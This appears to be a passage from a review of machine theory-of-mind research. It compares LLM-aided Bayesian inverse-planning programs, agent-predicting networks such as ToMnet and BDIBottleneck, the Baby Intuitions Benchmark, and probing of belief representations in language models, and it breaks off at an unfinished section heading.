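1. A language model turns the instructions into an environment model, written in a formal planning language. This lists the kinds of object, their properties and the effects of each action, such as which key opens which door. If the code is invalid, the model tries again.
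2. The language model writes an agent model, which lists the possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, and what the agent can see. All possibilities start with equal probability. If the agent can see everything, the model can leave beliefs out.
3. A version of the language model that can read images identifies what is in each square of each picture. The program then works out which action leads from one picture to the next.
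4. A planner estimates the value of each action, softmax turns these values into probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on 235 scenes. They took 78 from the food-truck study and 47 from a study in which viewers inferred how much an astronaut disliked each terrain and valued each package. The other 110 were mazes with doors, keys and gems, some with unusual rules about the keys. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small language model even at the time. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements, and includes OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that answered directly.

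| Judgement | LIRAS | LIRAS without steps of inference | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Mazes, one key per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Mazes, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Mazes, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
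| Mazes, keys of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Mazes, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The hand-written food-truck model scored 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires on 73 of the same 78 scenes. LIRAS, which had no hand-written model of food trucks, did about as well on beliefs but worse on desires.

In the middle column, Gemini received the environment and agent models it had written, but had to answer the questions itself. The low scores are strong evidence that a small language model needs a separate inference engine. They are weaker evidence about larger models, because the researchers did not give o3 the same code. Even without that code, o3 scored slightly higher than LIRAS in three rows, so the paper's claim that LIRAS outperformed the alternatives in every domain is too strong.

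The mazes with reusable keys show what the planner adds. In one scene, a player walks up and then turns right, towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people and LIRAS rate gem B most likely, because a player who wanted another gem would have fetched a nearer key on the left. If keys are reusable, the key on the right opens both blue doors on the way to gem A, and people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely. The other models rate only B likely. LIRAS needs only one rule changed in its code to handle reusable keys, because the planner recalculates every route. The mazes are also a fairer test than the food trucks, which may have appeared in a language model's training data.

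LIRAS still depends on detailed instructions from the researchers, which listed every action the agent could take and stated rules that people would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. It also works only on grids.

### AutoToM: from a story to a posterior

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that answers questions about stories in ordinary language. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. Without her knowledge, a monkey gets in and nibbles the petals. Kavya then starts to arrange the roses in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged.

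A language model first extracts the observable facts, including the state of the roses and what Kavya does. It then proposes a small set of variables that might be enough to answer the question: the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and discards unlikely ones. It also estimates the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, such as how likely Kavya is to believe the roses are fresh given what she observed. The program combines these estimates to calculate a 0.50 probability that she believes they are fresh.

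To decide whether this answer is good enough, AutoToM calculates a score:

U = −H − 0.02n, where H = −Σ P ln P

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if one answer is certain and 0.693 if two answers are equally likely. The number of hidden variables is n, and each one lowers the score slightly. With two equally likely answers and two hidden variables, the score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is below the required −0.693.

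AutoToM therefore adds Kavya's action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. The probability that she believes the roses are fresh rises to 0.97, and the score rises to −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, so the program accepts the answer. If adding variables had not helped, it could have considered an earlier event in a longer story.

For the probability that Kavya believes the roses are fresh to rise from 0.50 to 0.97, the new evidence must be about 32 times as likely if she believes this as if she believes they are damaged. That ratio comes from the language model's estimates. AutoToM has no planner to work out how bad a bouquet of damaged roses would be for her. The first version of its model also left out the story's statement that she did not know about the monkey, a clue any reader would use.

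AutoToM's score increases with confidence in an answer, even when that answer is wrong. Baker and colleagues compared their maze models by how probable each made the observed paths. AutoToM instead stops when one answer is probable enough, whether or not the variables it has chosen explain the behaviour well. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, the required probability is about 0.67.

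Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested AutoToM on five question sets, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as its language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o alone | Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,000 | 77.0 | 71.9 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 1,200 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 600 | 44.0 | 50.8 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 900 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 81.4 |
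| Hi-ToM | 200 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 72.5 |

AutoToM averaged 80.9%, close to the 82.7% it reached when the researchers chose the variables by hand. A version that always used the same full POMDP averaged only 72.0%, so choosing variables to suit the question helped. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on MMToM-QA, which has long descriptions of people searching for things, and smallest on BigToM, which includes Kavya's story. On BigToM, Gemini 2.0 Pro did almost as well by answering directly, whereas AutoToM needed about 14 calls to GPT-4o per question on average.

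The extra steps can also introduce mistakes. On ToMi questions about where an object really was, GPT-4o alone was 100% accurate, but AutoToM was only 93% accurate.

To infer what one person thinks another person believes, AutoToM takes one situation that the first person might think they are in, then repeats the inference from the second person's point of view. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) argues that probabilistic programs suit this kind of recursion better than Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked variables that AutoToM builds.

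### Asking about one hypothesis at a time

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested their program, LAIP, on a version of the food-truck problem. An agent starts near an open Chinese restaurant and walks past an open Mexican one until it can see that the Japanese one is closed. It then goes back and eats Chinese food, so it probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

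GPT-4o first wrote 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, each with a prior of 5%. At every step, it used what the agent could see from its current room to estimate how likely each move would be under each hypothesis. The program then updated the probabilities. By the end, LAIP gave the correct order of preference a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when it answered directly and 11.9% with a single prompt to reason step by step. In another version, the Japanese restaurant was open but the agent turned away, and LAIP lowered the probability to 0.3%.

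A second study tested seven language models on ten paths and compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. With GPT-4o, LAIP's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the observer's. GPT-4o did just as well when it applied Bayes' rule itself, using the likelihoods it had already estimated for the agent's actions under each hypothesis. Two weaker models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, did reliably better when ordinary code did this calculation. But with the usual prompts, which did not ask for these likelihoods separately, no model's answers correlated significantly with the observer's.

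Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgements for this task. They argue that LAIP probably matches people because similar Bayesian models have done so. However, LAIP could correlate highly with a model that fits people and still correlate less well with people. Even on a single task, if LAIP correlated at 0.94 with the model and the model at 0.90 with people, the correlation between LAIP and people could be as low as 0.70.

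LAIP can also discount actions that reveal little about preferences. In a further test, Gemma 2 played Alice, a character who preferred Thai and Indian food but could choose freely in only one of four scenes. In the others, illness or a limited menu affected her choice. LAIP gave her true preferences a combined probability of 0.371, against 0.047 for a model that answered directly, which mostly treated her plain meals as evidence that she liked plain food. LAIP correctly gave the forced meals little weight, but this is only one story.

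### Learning likelihoods from simulated people

MMToM-QA tests inferences from video as well as text. Its 134 videos show simulated people searching an apartment for household objects and average 36 actions each. Half of its 600 questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. In one question, Mark has been looking for salmon, has already checked the stove and four cabinets, and is about to open the microwave. AutoToM gave a probability of 0.998 that he thinks there is salmon in it.

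Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used a language model to estimate how likely each action is under each combination of goal and belief. To improve these estimates, they trained a small language model on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with the characters' goals, beliefs and actions. They then used the effect of that training to adjust a much larger model:

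P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a)

For example, suppose the large model gives opening a cabinet a probability of 0.4 and opening a basket 0.6. Suppose also that training raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered its probability for the basket from 0.7 to 0.4. The adjusted probability for the cabinet is then 0.70. This combines the large model's general knowledge with what the small model has learned about how these characters behave.

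With video and text, the program answered 81.3% of questions correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier program and 93.0% for people. With text alone, it scored 77.8%, compared with 61.5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6% for o3-mini, another reasoning model, when they answered directly.

| Llama 3.1 model that supplies the likelihoods | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained for this task | 65.2% |
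| 405 billion parameters, untrained for this task | 69.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained on the simulated videos | 75.7% |
| 405 billion parameters, adjusted by the trained small model | 81.3% |

All four versions use the same Bayesian calculation, so the differences in their results come from the likelihoods. Training helped more than making the model fifty times larger. What the program learned also applied beyond the original apartment, because accuracy stayed at about 80% when the researchers moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle or outer space. But the characters in the training videos came from the same simulator as those in the test, so the results do not show that the program has learned how real people search.

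### Do stronger language models still need the extra structure?

The four Bayesian programs used language models released by mid-2025, which are now well behind the strongest. LAIP's results with GPT-4o suggest that better models may no longer need ordinary code to apply Bayes' rule. However, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length generally did no better on questions about mental states than comparable models without that training. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning does make answers to such questions more robust.

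The best evidence from current models concerns HOPTRACE, a non-Bayesian program from *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests it on questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. A language model reads the story once and records each event, who knew about it and who knew that they knew. A short piece of code then looks up the answer, without a planner or any probabilities.

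| Percentage correct | New questions | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning step by step | 58.0 | 80.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol with HOPTRACE | 78.4 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning step by step | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with HOPTRACE | 77.0 | 87.6 |

With GPT-6 Sol, HOPTRACE helped greatly on 500 new questions but hardly at all on Hi-ToM, where many questions can be answered using shortcuts. For example, if Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched the cake's last move together, that event alone answers the whole question about their nested beliefs. You et al. found that for 85% of Hi-ToM's hardest questions, the correct answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location. AutoToM's result on Hi-ToM is therefore weaker evidence that it tracks several layers of belief.

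Explicit structure can therefore still help a strong model when a question requires many separate steps. HOPTRACE's advantage comes from tracking who knows what, so it does not show that a strong model would benefit from a Bayesian planner. Researchers could test this by giving a current model the code that LIRAS writes and comparing the model's answers with the planner's. They would need new scenes with unfamiliar rules, because old question sets may be too easy or already familiar to the model.

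### Where the knowledge sits

The programs can all look like inverse planning from the outside, but the knowledge they use comes from different places.

| Program | Goals and beliefs considered | Probability of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Food-truck model | Written by researchers | Planner |
| LIRAS | Written by a language model | Planner |
| AutoToM | Written by a language model | Language model |
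| LAIP | Written by a language model | Language model |
| Scalable Bayesian planner (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues) | Taken from the question | Language model, adjusted by training on simulated people |

In LIRAS, a researcher can trace an answer back to the stated goals, costs and rules. If the code wrongly lets the student walk through a building, the researcher can correct that line and run the program again. This is more useful than asking a language model to explain its answer. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 for reasons, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements, even where its final answer was similar to people's.

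Researchers can inspect AutoToM and LAIP less fully. They can see that AutoToM considered whether Kavya thought the roses were damaged, and they can check the probabilities it used, which can reveal an absurd or stereotyped hypothesis. But they can't see why the language model considered one action more likely than another. It might have represented Kavya's aims and the consequences of her choices, or it might have learned that people in stories usually use things they think are in good condition, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either case.

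A robot described in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) relies even more on language models to work out what a person is trying to build. The program has the structure of inverse planning, but one call to a language model predicts the person's actions under each possible goal, and another judges how well these predictions match what the person did.

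These programs are therefore weaker evidence for the theory of human observers than their accuracy suggests. They show that it helps to ask how someone would act under each possible goal or belief. Except in LIRAS, they do not show that a rational planner is the right way to answer that question, because a program will do well if its language model's estimates are good, however the model produces them.

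A program can also be accurate without answering as people do. On MMToM-QA's goal questions, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5% from text alone and people scored 74.0%. But LAIP did worse than people when the character had a false belief (46.6% against 76.7%) and better when the character had just updated a belief (80.4% against 65.0%). People also got only a third of the new questions in *Beyond Belief Nesting* right, although they could not reread the stories. A program that answers most of those questions correctly is a poor model of the people who took the test, though it may be a useful tool.

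In a false-belief task reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the place where a character falsely believed an object was. It showed no sign of the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let our own knowledge affect what we think others believe. A model of human observers should reproduce that tendency where people have it. Of the Bayesian programs discussed in this section, only LIRAS was tested directly against people's graded judgements, and it also kept a separate planner.

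## Networks trained to predict agents without a built-in planner

In the programs described so far, a person or a language model supplied the list of possible goals and beliefs. A network can also learn to predict agents from their behaviour alone, without being told that agents have goals or beliefs. If it predicts well, it may have developed internal variables that function like goals and beliefs, or it may have found a shortcut. SocialGNN, for example, judged relationships well from visible features without representing anyone's goals.

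Evidence that a network has such variables comes in four grades:

1. Prediction: the network correctly predicts what agents do.
2. Decoding: researchers can read an agent's goal or belief from the network's internal activity.
3. Causal use: when researchers change that activity, the prediction changes as it should if the agent had a different goal or belief.
4. Transfer: the same variable still does this in situations unlike those in training.

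Suppose a network predicts that the hungry student will walk round the building. It might do so because it has seen many similar walks. If researchers can also decode a variable representing his hope for a Mexican truck, the network contains that information but may not use it. If they change the variable to represent a hope for Korean food and the network then predicts that he will stop at the first truck, the variable affects the prediction. If the same change also works on a new campus with different streets, the variable functions as a desire.

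### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of artificial agents in small grid worlds. They deliberately did not assume a rational planner. In each round of training, ToMnet received a few past episodes of one agent's behaviour and predicted what that agent would do in a new episode. Training covered many agents, so ToMnet could learn both what agents generally do and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

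ToMnet has three parts. The character network turns each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The mental-state network summarises the current episode so far. The prediction network uses both outputs to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit. The names reflect the designers' intentions, but nothing in the training forces the mental-state network's output to represent a mental state.

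The first agents acted at random. Each had its own fixed probabilities for five actions, and a parameter α set how varied these were in the population. An ideal Bayesian observer who has seen an agent move left once gives this probability that it will move left next:

P(left) = (1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

In a population with α = 0.01, most agents nearly always repeat one action, so after seeing an agent act once, the ideal probability that it will repeat that action is 0.96. With α = 3, the probability is only 0.25, barely above the 0.20 for an unobserved agent. ToMnet approximated these ideal predictions for whichever population it had trained on. This is amortised inference, with the prior learned from the population instead of written by a researcher.

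The next agents planned optimal routes to one of four objects. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character summary to two numbers, agents with different favourite objects fell into visibly different groups. The researchers then made the penalty for each step 50 times as large for a fifth of the agents. If ToMnet's input showed an agent going out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek that object from anywhere. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby one again. Children make similar inferences about effort and rewards.

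The third group of agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some could not see the maze, some saw the 5-by-5 square around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and predicted the behaviour of 120 others. Its character summary needed more numbers than before, and the researchers could see little structure in it. After they added a penalty for carrying unnecessary information, two of the numbers separated the three kinds of agent, and two others separated the agents' favourite objects. So failing to find a variable in a network does not show that the information is missing, because it may be spread out in a form that is hard to read.

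The penalised summary also revealed that the agents without memory explored by following walls, some always keeping to the left and others to the right, which the researchers had not known. When Rabinowitz and colleagues set the summary to the centre of one group or the other, ToMnet's predicted routes changed direction. This is evidence that ToMnet used the information in the summary to make its predictions, though that information concerned a habit of movement rather than a goal or belief.

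To test false beliefs, the researchers made agents visit a marked square before returning to their favourite object. When an agent reached the square, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. An agent that could not see the swap went back towards the object's old position. Although ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, it correctly predicted that agents would ignore swaps outside their view and respond to swaps within it. It did not learn a sharp limit to what an agent could see, and it overestimated the effect of distant changes. Its predictions followed much the same pattern when its training had included no swaps.

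Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an understanding of others' representations can arise from observing competent agents. A simpler rule, that things far from an agent rarely affect its next step, would explain much of the result. This rule works without representing what the agent believes, as does the rule that seeing means knowing, which might explain some toddlers' success. ToMnet also predicted that agents would later correct their course, which is harder to explain by such a rule. A more direct test would edit the mental-state summary to match a different belief and check whether the predicted route changed.

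In a final experiment, ToMnet did predict beliefs explicitly. The researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet on those reports. The experiment shows that a network can learn to infer beliefs from behaviour when it is given belief labels, which are rarely available for real behaviour. The reports also had no effect on the agents' actions.

### A network with a place for beliefs and desires

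In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network, BDIBottleneck, with separate sets of outputs for beliefs and desires, instead of leaving these to emerge. Its data came from simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 places, grouped into six kinds of activity such as getting food or attending a class. Each pedestrian had lasting preferences and might wrongly believe that up to five places were closed. On each journey, the pedestrian chose an activity, picked a place for it that they believed was open, and took a nearly shortest route there.

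The network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten earlier journeys. It estimates beliefs by comparing these with five recent ones, because someone who stops visiting a favourite café may think it has closed. It then predicts the destination:

P(destination) = f(desires, beliefs, path so far)

The desires and beliefs are lists of 24 numbers, one for each place. Earlier journeys can affect the prediction only through these lists, so the researchers call them a bottleneck. The simulator supplies the correct desires, beliefs and destinations during training, but the network receives only journeys during testing.

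The table shows how often each model identified the right destination for new pedestrians with unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs. A random guess would be right 4% of the time.

| Model | Half the path seen | Whole path seen |
|---|---|---|
| Network given the current path only | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Network given earlier journeys too | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| The same, also trained on desire and belief labels | 28.8% | 44.9% |
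| BDIBottleneck | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Bayesian inverse planner | 39.8% | 94.2% |

The third and fourth rows have the same data and labels, so the bottleneck accounts for most of the improvement in this test. Doering and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the labels explain part of the gain and that the bottleneck's distinctive benefit is letting researchers edit the desires and beliefs.

The planner's large lead at the end of the path is not strong evidence for planning, because the planner was given a model of how pedestrians choose their steps, and the networks averaged over every step of the path, which reduced the influence of the last one. Halfway along, where the destination is still uncertain, BDIBottleneck did almost as well as the planner.

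Replacing a pedestrian's inferred desires with an interest in a single activity raised the predicted probability of places for that activity by an average of 34 percentage points. Replacing them with the average desires inferred for pedestrians pursuing that activity raised it by about 15 percentage points.

Editing the beliefs had a much smaller effect. When the researchers marked a pedestrian's real destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Simulated pedestrians never set out for a place they believe is closed, so a network that had learned this rule would have lowered the probability almost to zero. When the researchers treated each pedestrian, rather than each journey, as one observation, the effect was clear only for new pedestrians (p = 0.0006, compared with 0.052 for familiar ones).

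Another test compared the network's edited predictions with what a simulated pedestrian would do after the same change of mind. The network's first choice matched the simulator's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit, and the simulator's choice was among the network's top five in 33% to 47%. These rates are above chance, and perfect agreement was impossible because the pedestrians choose partly at random.

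The belief outputs contributed little to the network's predictions, since a version without them predicted destinations within one percentage point of the full model. The full network was also scored on identifying places that a pedestrian wrongly believed were closed. This score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, peaked at 40% and then fell to 33%. The researchers attribute the fall to training that increasingly favoured predicting the destination. Training to predict did not produce an accurate belief variable, even though the network had labels and belief outputs.

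### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

ToMnet's test mazes resembled its training mazes. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts infant experiments to test whether networks can apply what they have learned to new combinations of events. In each test, a simple shape moves around a grid in eight short videos, followed by two possible endings. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos, so a network that only compares appearances will choose wrongly. A network passes if its largest prediction error is greater for the unexpected ending, which would happen half the time by chance.

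The benchmark covers five expectations:

- An agent's goal is an object and not the place where the object usually is.
- One agent's preference says nothing about another's.
- An agent may take a less preferred object if it cannot reach its favourite.
- An agent fetches a key only when it needs to remove a barrier.
- An agent that has moved efficiently will continue to do so, but an agent that has not may do either.

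Networks first train on 28,000 other episodes, which show navigation and choice separately. In some, an agent crosses the grid to a single object, while in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. The preference test combines the two, because the agent has to cross the grid to reach the object it prefers.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predicted the agent's actions, and Video-RNN predicted the next video frame. The following year, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presented HBToM, a hierarchical Bayesian theory of mind. Its scores are in the last column of the table.

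| Test (% correct) | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is an object, not a place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Preference belongs to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Favourite object out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Old path is no longer efficient | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Agent was inefficient before | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| No barrier, so no need for the key | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
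| Key needed only if barrier blocks object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The networks' mistakes show which shortcuts they had learned. BC-MLP scored far below chance on the first test because it had linked the agent's preference to a place. The other two, both recurrent networks, mostly predicted that an agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen eight times before. All three were good at finding short paths, but the recurrent networks predicted efficient paths even for agents that had just moved inefficiently. They generally predicted that the agent would go straight to the object, so they did well when there was no barrier and badly when one was in the way.

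HBToM uses the same softmax planner as the maze models, but it also learns each agent's preferences and β from the eight videos. Suppose its prior is equivalent to having seen the agent choose each of two objects once. After the agent chooses the blue object eight times, the probability that it will choose blue again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent then goes to the red object, the model shifts its goal probabilities by 0.9, which counts as a large surprise. If a new agent goes to the red object, the shift is only 0.5, because the model starts afresh for each agent. If the blue object is out of reach, the model removes it from the possible goals, so choosing red produces no surprise. The model infers a low β for an agent that wanders through all eight videos, so further wandering produces no surprise either.

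Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute the high scores to this prior knowledge. But they gave the model the positions of the objects, the penalties for moves and the rules for keys and locks, and they used artificial examples to adjust its measure of surprise. The result shows that these assumptions are sufficient for the tests, but not that a network would need them or could learn them.

Infants also don't always give the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the benchmark's videos to 11-month-olds over video calls. In the larger of two experiments, 58 infants looked longer when an agent switched to a new object (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needlessly long path (p = 0.008). Their looking times did not differ reliably when the videos tested whether a preference belongs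 to one agent, or whether an agent would change its goal when its favourite object was out of reach. HBToM's 99% on these two tests might match how adults would answer, but it exceeds what the infants showed, which makes HBToM a poorer model of infants. The networks still failed the test of object goals, which the infants did recognise.

Learned systems have improved since. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video transformer, which can relate distant moments directly, matched infants more closely than the recurrent networks did, although an analysis of its errors was less favourable. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, reported the best results yet by a learned system on three of the five tasks, with gains of up to 48.9%. Their network,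 IRENE, could link preferences to particular agents and was better at telling efficient agents from inefficient ones. The earlier failures therefore did not reflect a fixed limit of learning from examples, and IRENE's results are not an upper limit for systems in 2026.

*AGENT* (2021), a similar benchmark with three-dimensional animations, compares Bayesian inverse planning with a theory-of-mind network. It concludes that a model needs a learned or built-in representation of how agents plan, including their costs and rewards, to reach human-level performance on its tests. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether a learned system has such a representation, because they measure its predictions and not the variables behind them.

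### Reading and changing beliefs in language models

Language models learn from text in which people mention, hide and mistake one another's beliefs. To find out whether a model represents a character's belief, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the belief from the model's internal activity:

P(belief is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + c)))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the model. The researchers give the model many stories in which they know what the character believes, and adjust the weights w and the constant c until the probe gives the right answers. They then test the probe on other stories. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activity, from "the character is wrong" towards "the character is right".

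*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applies probes to attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Many heads mainly encoded what an all-knowing observer, or oracle, would believe, while a separate group encoded both the oracle's beliefs and the character's. The second group is the important finding because a character's belief usually matches the facts, so a model that tracked only the facts would often seem to track beliefs too. If a probe can still recover both beliefs when they differ, the activity contains information about the character's perspective as well as about the world.

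Even so, a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the belief. In the story about the florist Kavya, a monkey damages her roses without her knowledge. If every false-belief story contained a phrase such as "without her knowledge", the probe could succeed by detecting the phrase. And if the probe did find Kavya's belief, the model might still not use that information when it answered.

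An intervention tests whether the model uses it. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* reports that altering the belief representations it had found markedly changed how well the models reasoned about characters' minds, and that the findings extended to other kinds of social reasoning task. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) first probes models that process both images and text, then selects the K attention heads whose activity best distinguishes true beliefs from false ones. While the model is working, the researchers push the activity of each selected head along the probe's direction:

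x′ = x + ασθ

In this formula, θ is the direction, σ is how much the head's activity normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. For example, if σ is 0.2 and α is 5, the activity moves by 1. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered activity. The paper reports that this made the models better at representing beliefs and separating one perspective from another.

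Both results are stronger evidence than decoding alone, because changing the models' activity changed what they did. However, a change that makes answers better or worse in general could work by altering how strongly the model uses information about who saw what, without specifying any particular belief. A more specific test would change the model's representation of Kavya's belief about the roses from "fresh" to "damaged" without changing its representation of the facts. The model should then predict that she will throw the roses away, while still answering correctly that the monkey damaged them. A change of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

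Doering and colleagues argue that their network has a belief that researchers can edit, whereas language models do not naturally have one. Researchers can intervene on a language model's attention heads, which weakens this contrast, but they have to find the right heads first, and what those heads represent is less certain than what a labelled output means.

Early reports that language models did well on false-belief tests led to studies in which slightly altered tests made them fail, as Doering and colleagues recount. One of these, Tomer Ullman's 2023 paper, described the alterations as trivial. The strongest models are now far better, so those failures are a poor guide to current accuracy, but the method is still useful. Suppose the monkey damages the roses behind a glass door while Kavya watches. The story is nearly the same, but she should now believe that the roses are damaged. A probe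 that still reads "fresh", or a model that still says she will put them in a bouquet, has learned the usual plot.

Stronger evidence of transfer would require using the same probe direction on stories with different objects, wordings and consequences. The same change of belief should lead the model to predict that Kavya discards the roses in one story, complains to a supplier in another and warns a customer in a third. If each kind of story needs a new direction, the model may have learned many separate regularities about what people say and do, and no general variable for what someone believes.

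### Why goals are easier to find than beliefs

The table gives the highest grade of evidence that each finding supports. It leaves out HBToM, because its designers built in its variables.

| Finding | Goals, preferences or habits | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | Decoding for preferences, causal use for a habit | Prediction, or decoding with labels |
| BDIBottleneck | Causal use, with labels | Weak causal use, with labels |
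| First networks on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark | Prediction, mostly in familiar situations | Not tested |
| IRENE | Prediction in some new situations | Not tested |
| Attention heads in language models | Not tested | Causal use, possibly not specific to one belief, with some sign of transfer |
| Attention heads in multimodal models | Not tested | Causal use, possibly not specific to one belief |

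BDIBottleneck's desires also worked for new pedestrians, but this transfer is limited because those pedestrians walked around the same town and followed the same rules. Among networks that learned from agents' movements, there is stronger evidence that they represent goals and preferences than that they represent beliefs. A likely reason is that an agent's goal affects nearly every step it takes, whereas its beliefs matter separately only when they differ from the facts. If pedestrians always knew which places were open, a network could predict their movements just as well from the facts, without representing their beliefs.

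Doering and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they made false beliefs more common in the simulator. The network became better at identifying which places a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, although beliefs remained harder to infer than desires.

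## What a world model of human data would have to represent

ToMnet and BDIBottleneck learned from simulated agents in small, uniform worlds. A world model trained on human records would have to predict the behaviour of many more people in many more settings. This variety would arguably push it towards containing latent agents, which are sets of unobserved variables that play the roles of someone's goals, beliefs and planning.

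Much depends on what the model is for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A model that forecasts a city's ice-cream sales may need the temperature and the date but nobody's tastes. The argument concerns models that must predict what particular people will say and do, including in situations that the records do not cover:

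1. People's goals and beliefs are among the causes of what they write, buy and do, and so of the records they leave.
2. A model with variables for these goals and beliefs can use the same variables in many situations.
3. Training rewards accurate prediction and, at least indirectly, economical prediction.
4. Training therefore favours models that have such variables.

### Twenty people and fifty street layouts

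Suppose the records cover 20 people in 50 street layouts, and each person always heads for the same kind of place, such as a bakery or a library. A model that memorises journeys has to store 1,000 routes, one for each person in each layout. A model that plans can store 20 goals, 50 maps and one planner. When a new layout is added, the planning model needs only one more map. The memorising model needs 20 more routes, and it cannot predict any of them until someone has walked them.

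Counting items understates the memory that planning needs, because a planner takes more memory than a route. Planning therefore saves memory only when the records are varied enough. Suppose that a goal takes a tenth as much memory as a route, a map five times as much and the planner 200 times as much. The planning model then takes as much memory as 2 + 250 + 200 = 452 routes, less than half the 1,000 that memorising takes. With only ten layouts, it takes as much as 2 + 50 + 200 = 252 routes, more than the 200 that memorising takes.

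False beliefs increase the planning model's advantage over storing routes. If each person may wrongly think that any one of ten streets is closed, each has 11 possible states of belief in each layout, and there are up to 11,000 routes to store. The planning model needs only one more variable per person. But as with the simulated pedestrians, it may not learn that variable if people are almost never wrong, because the variable would barely improve its predictions in training.

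### How well the argument holds up

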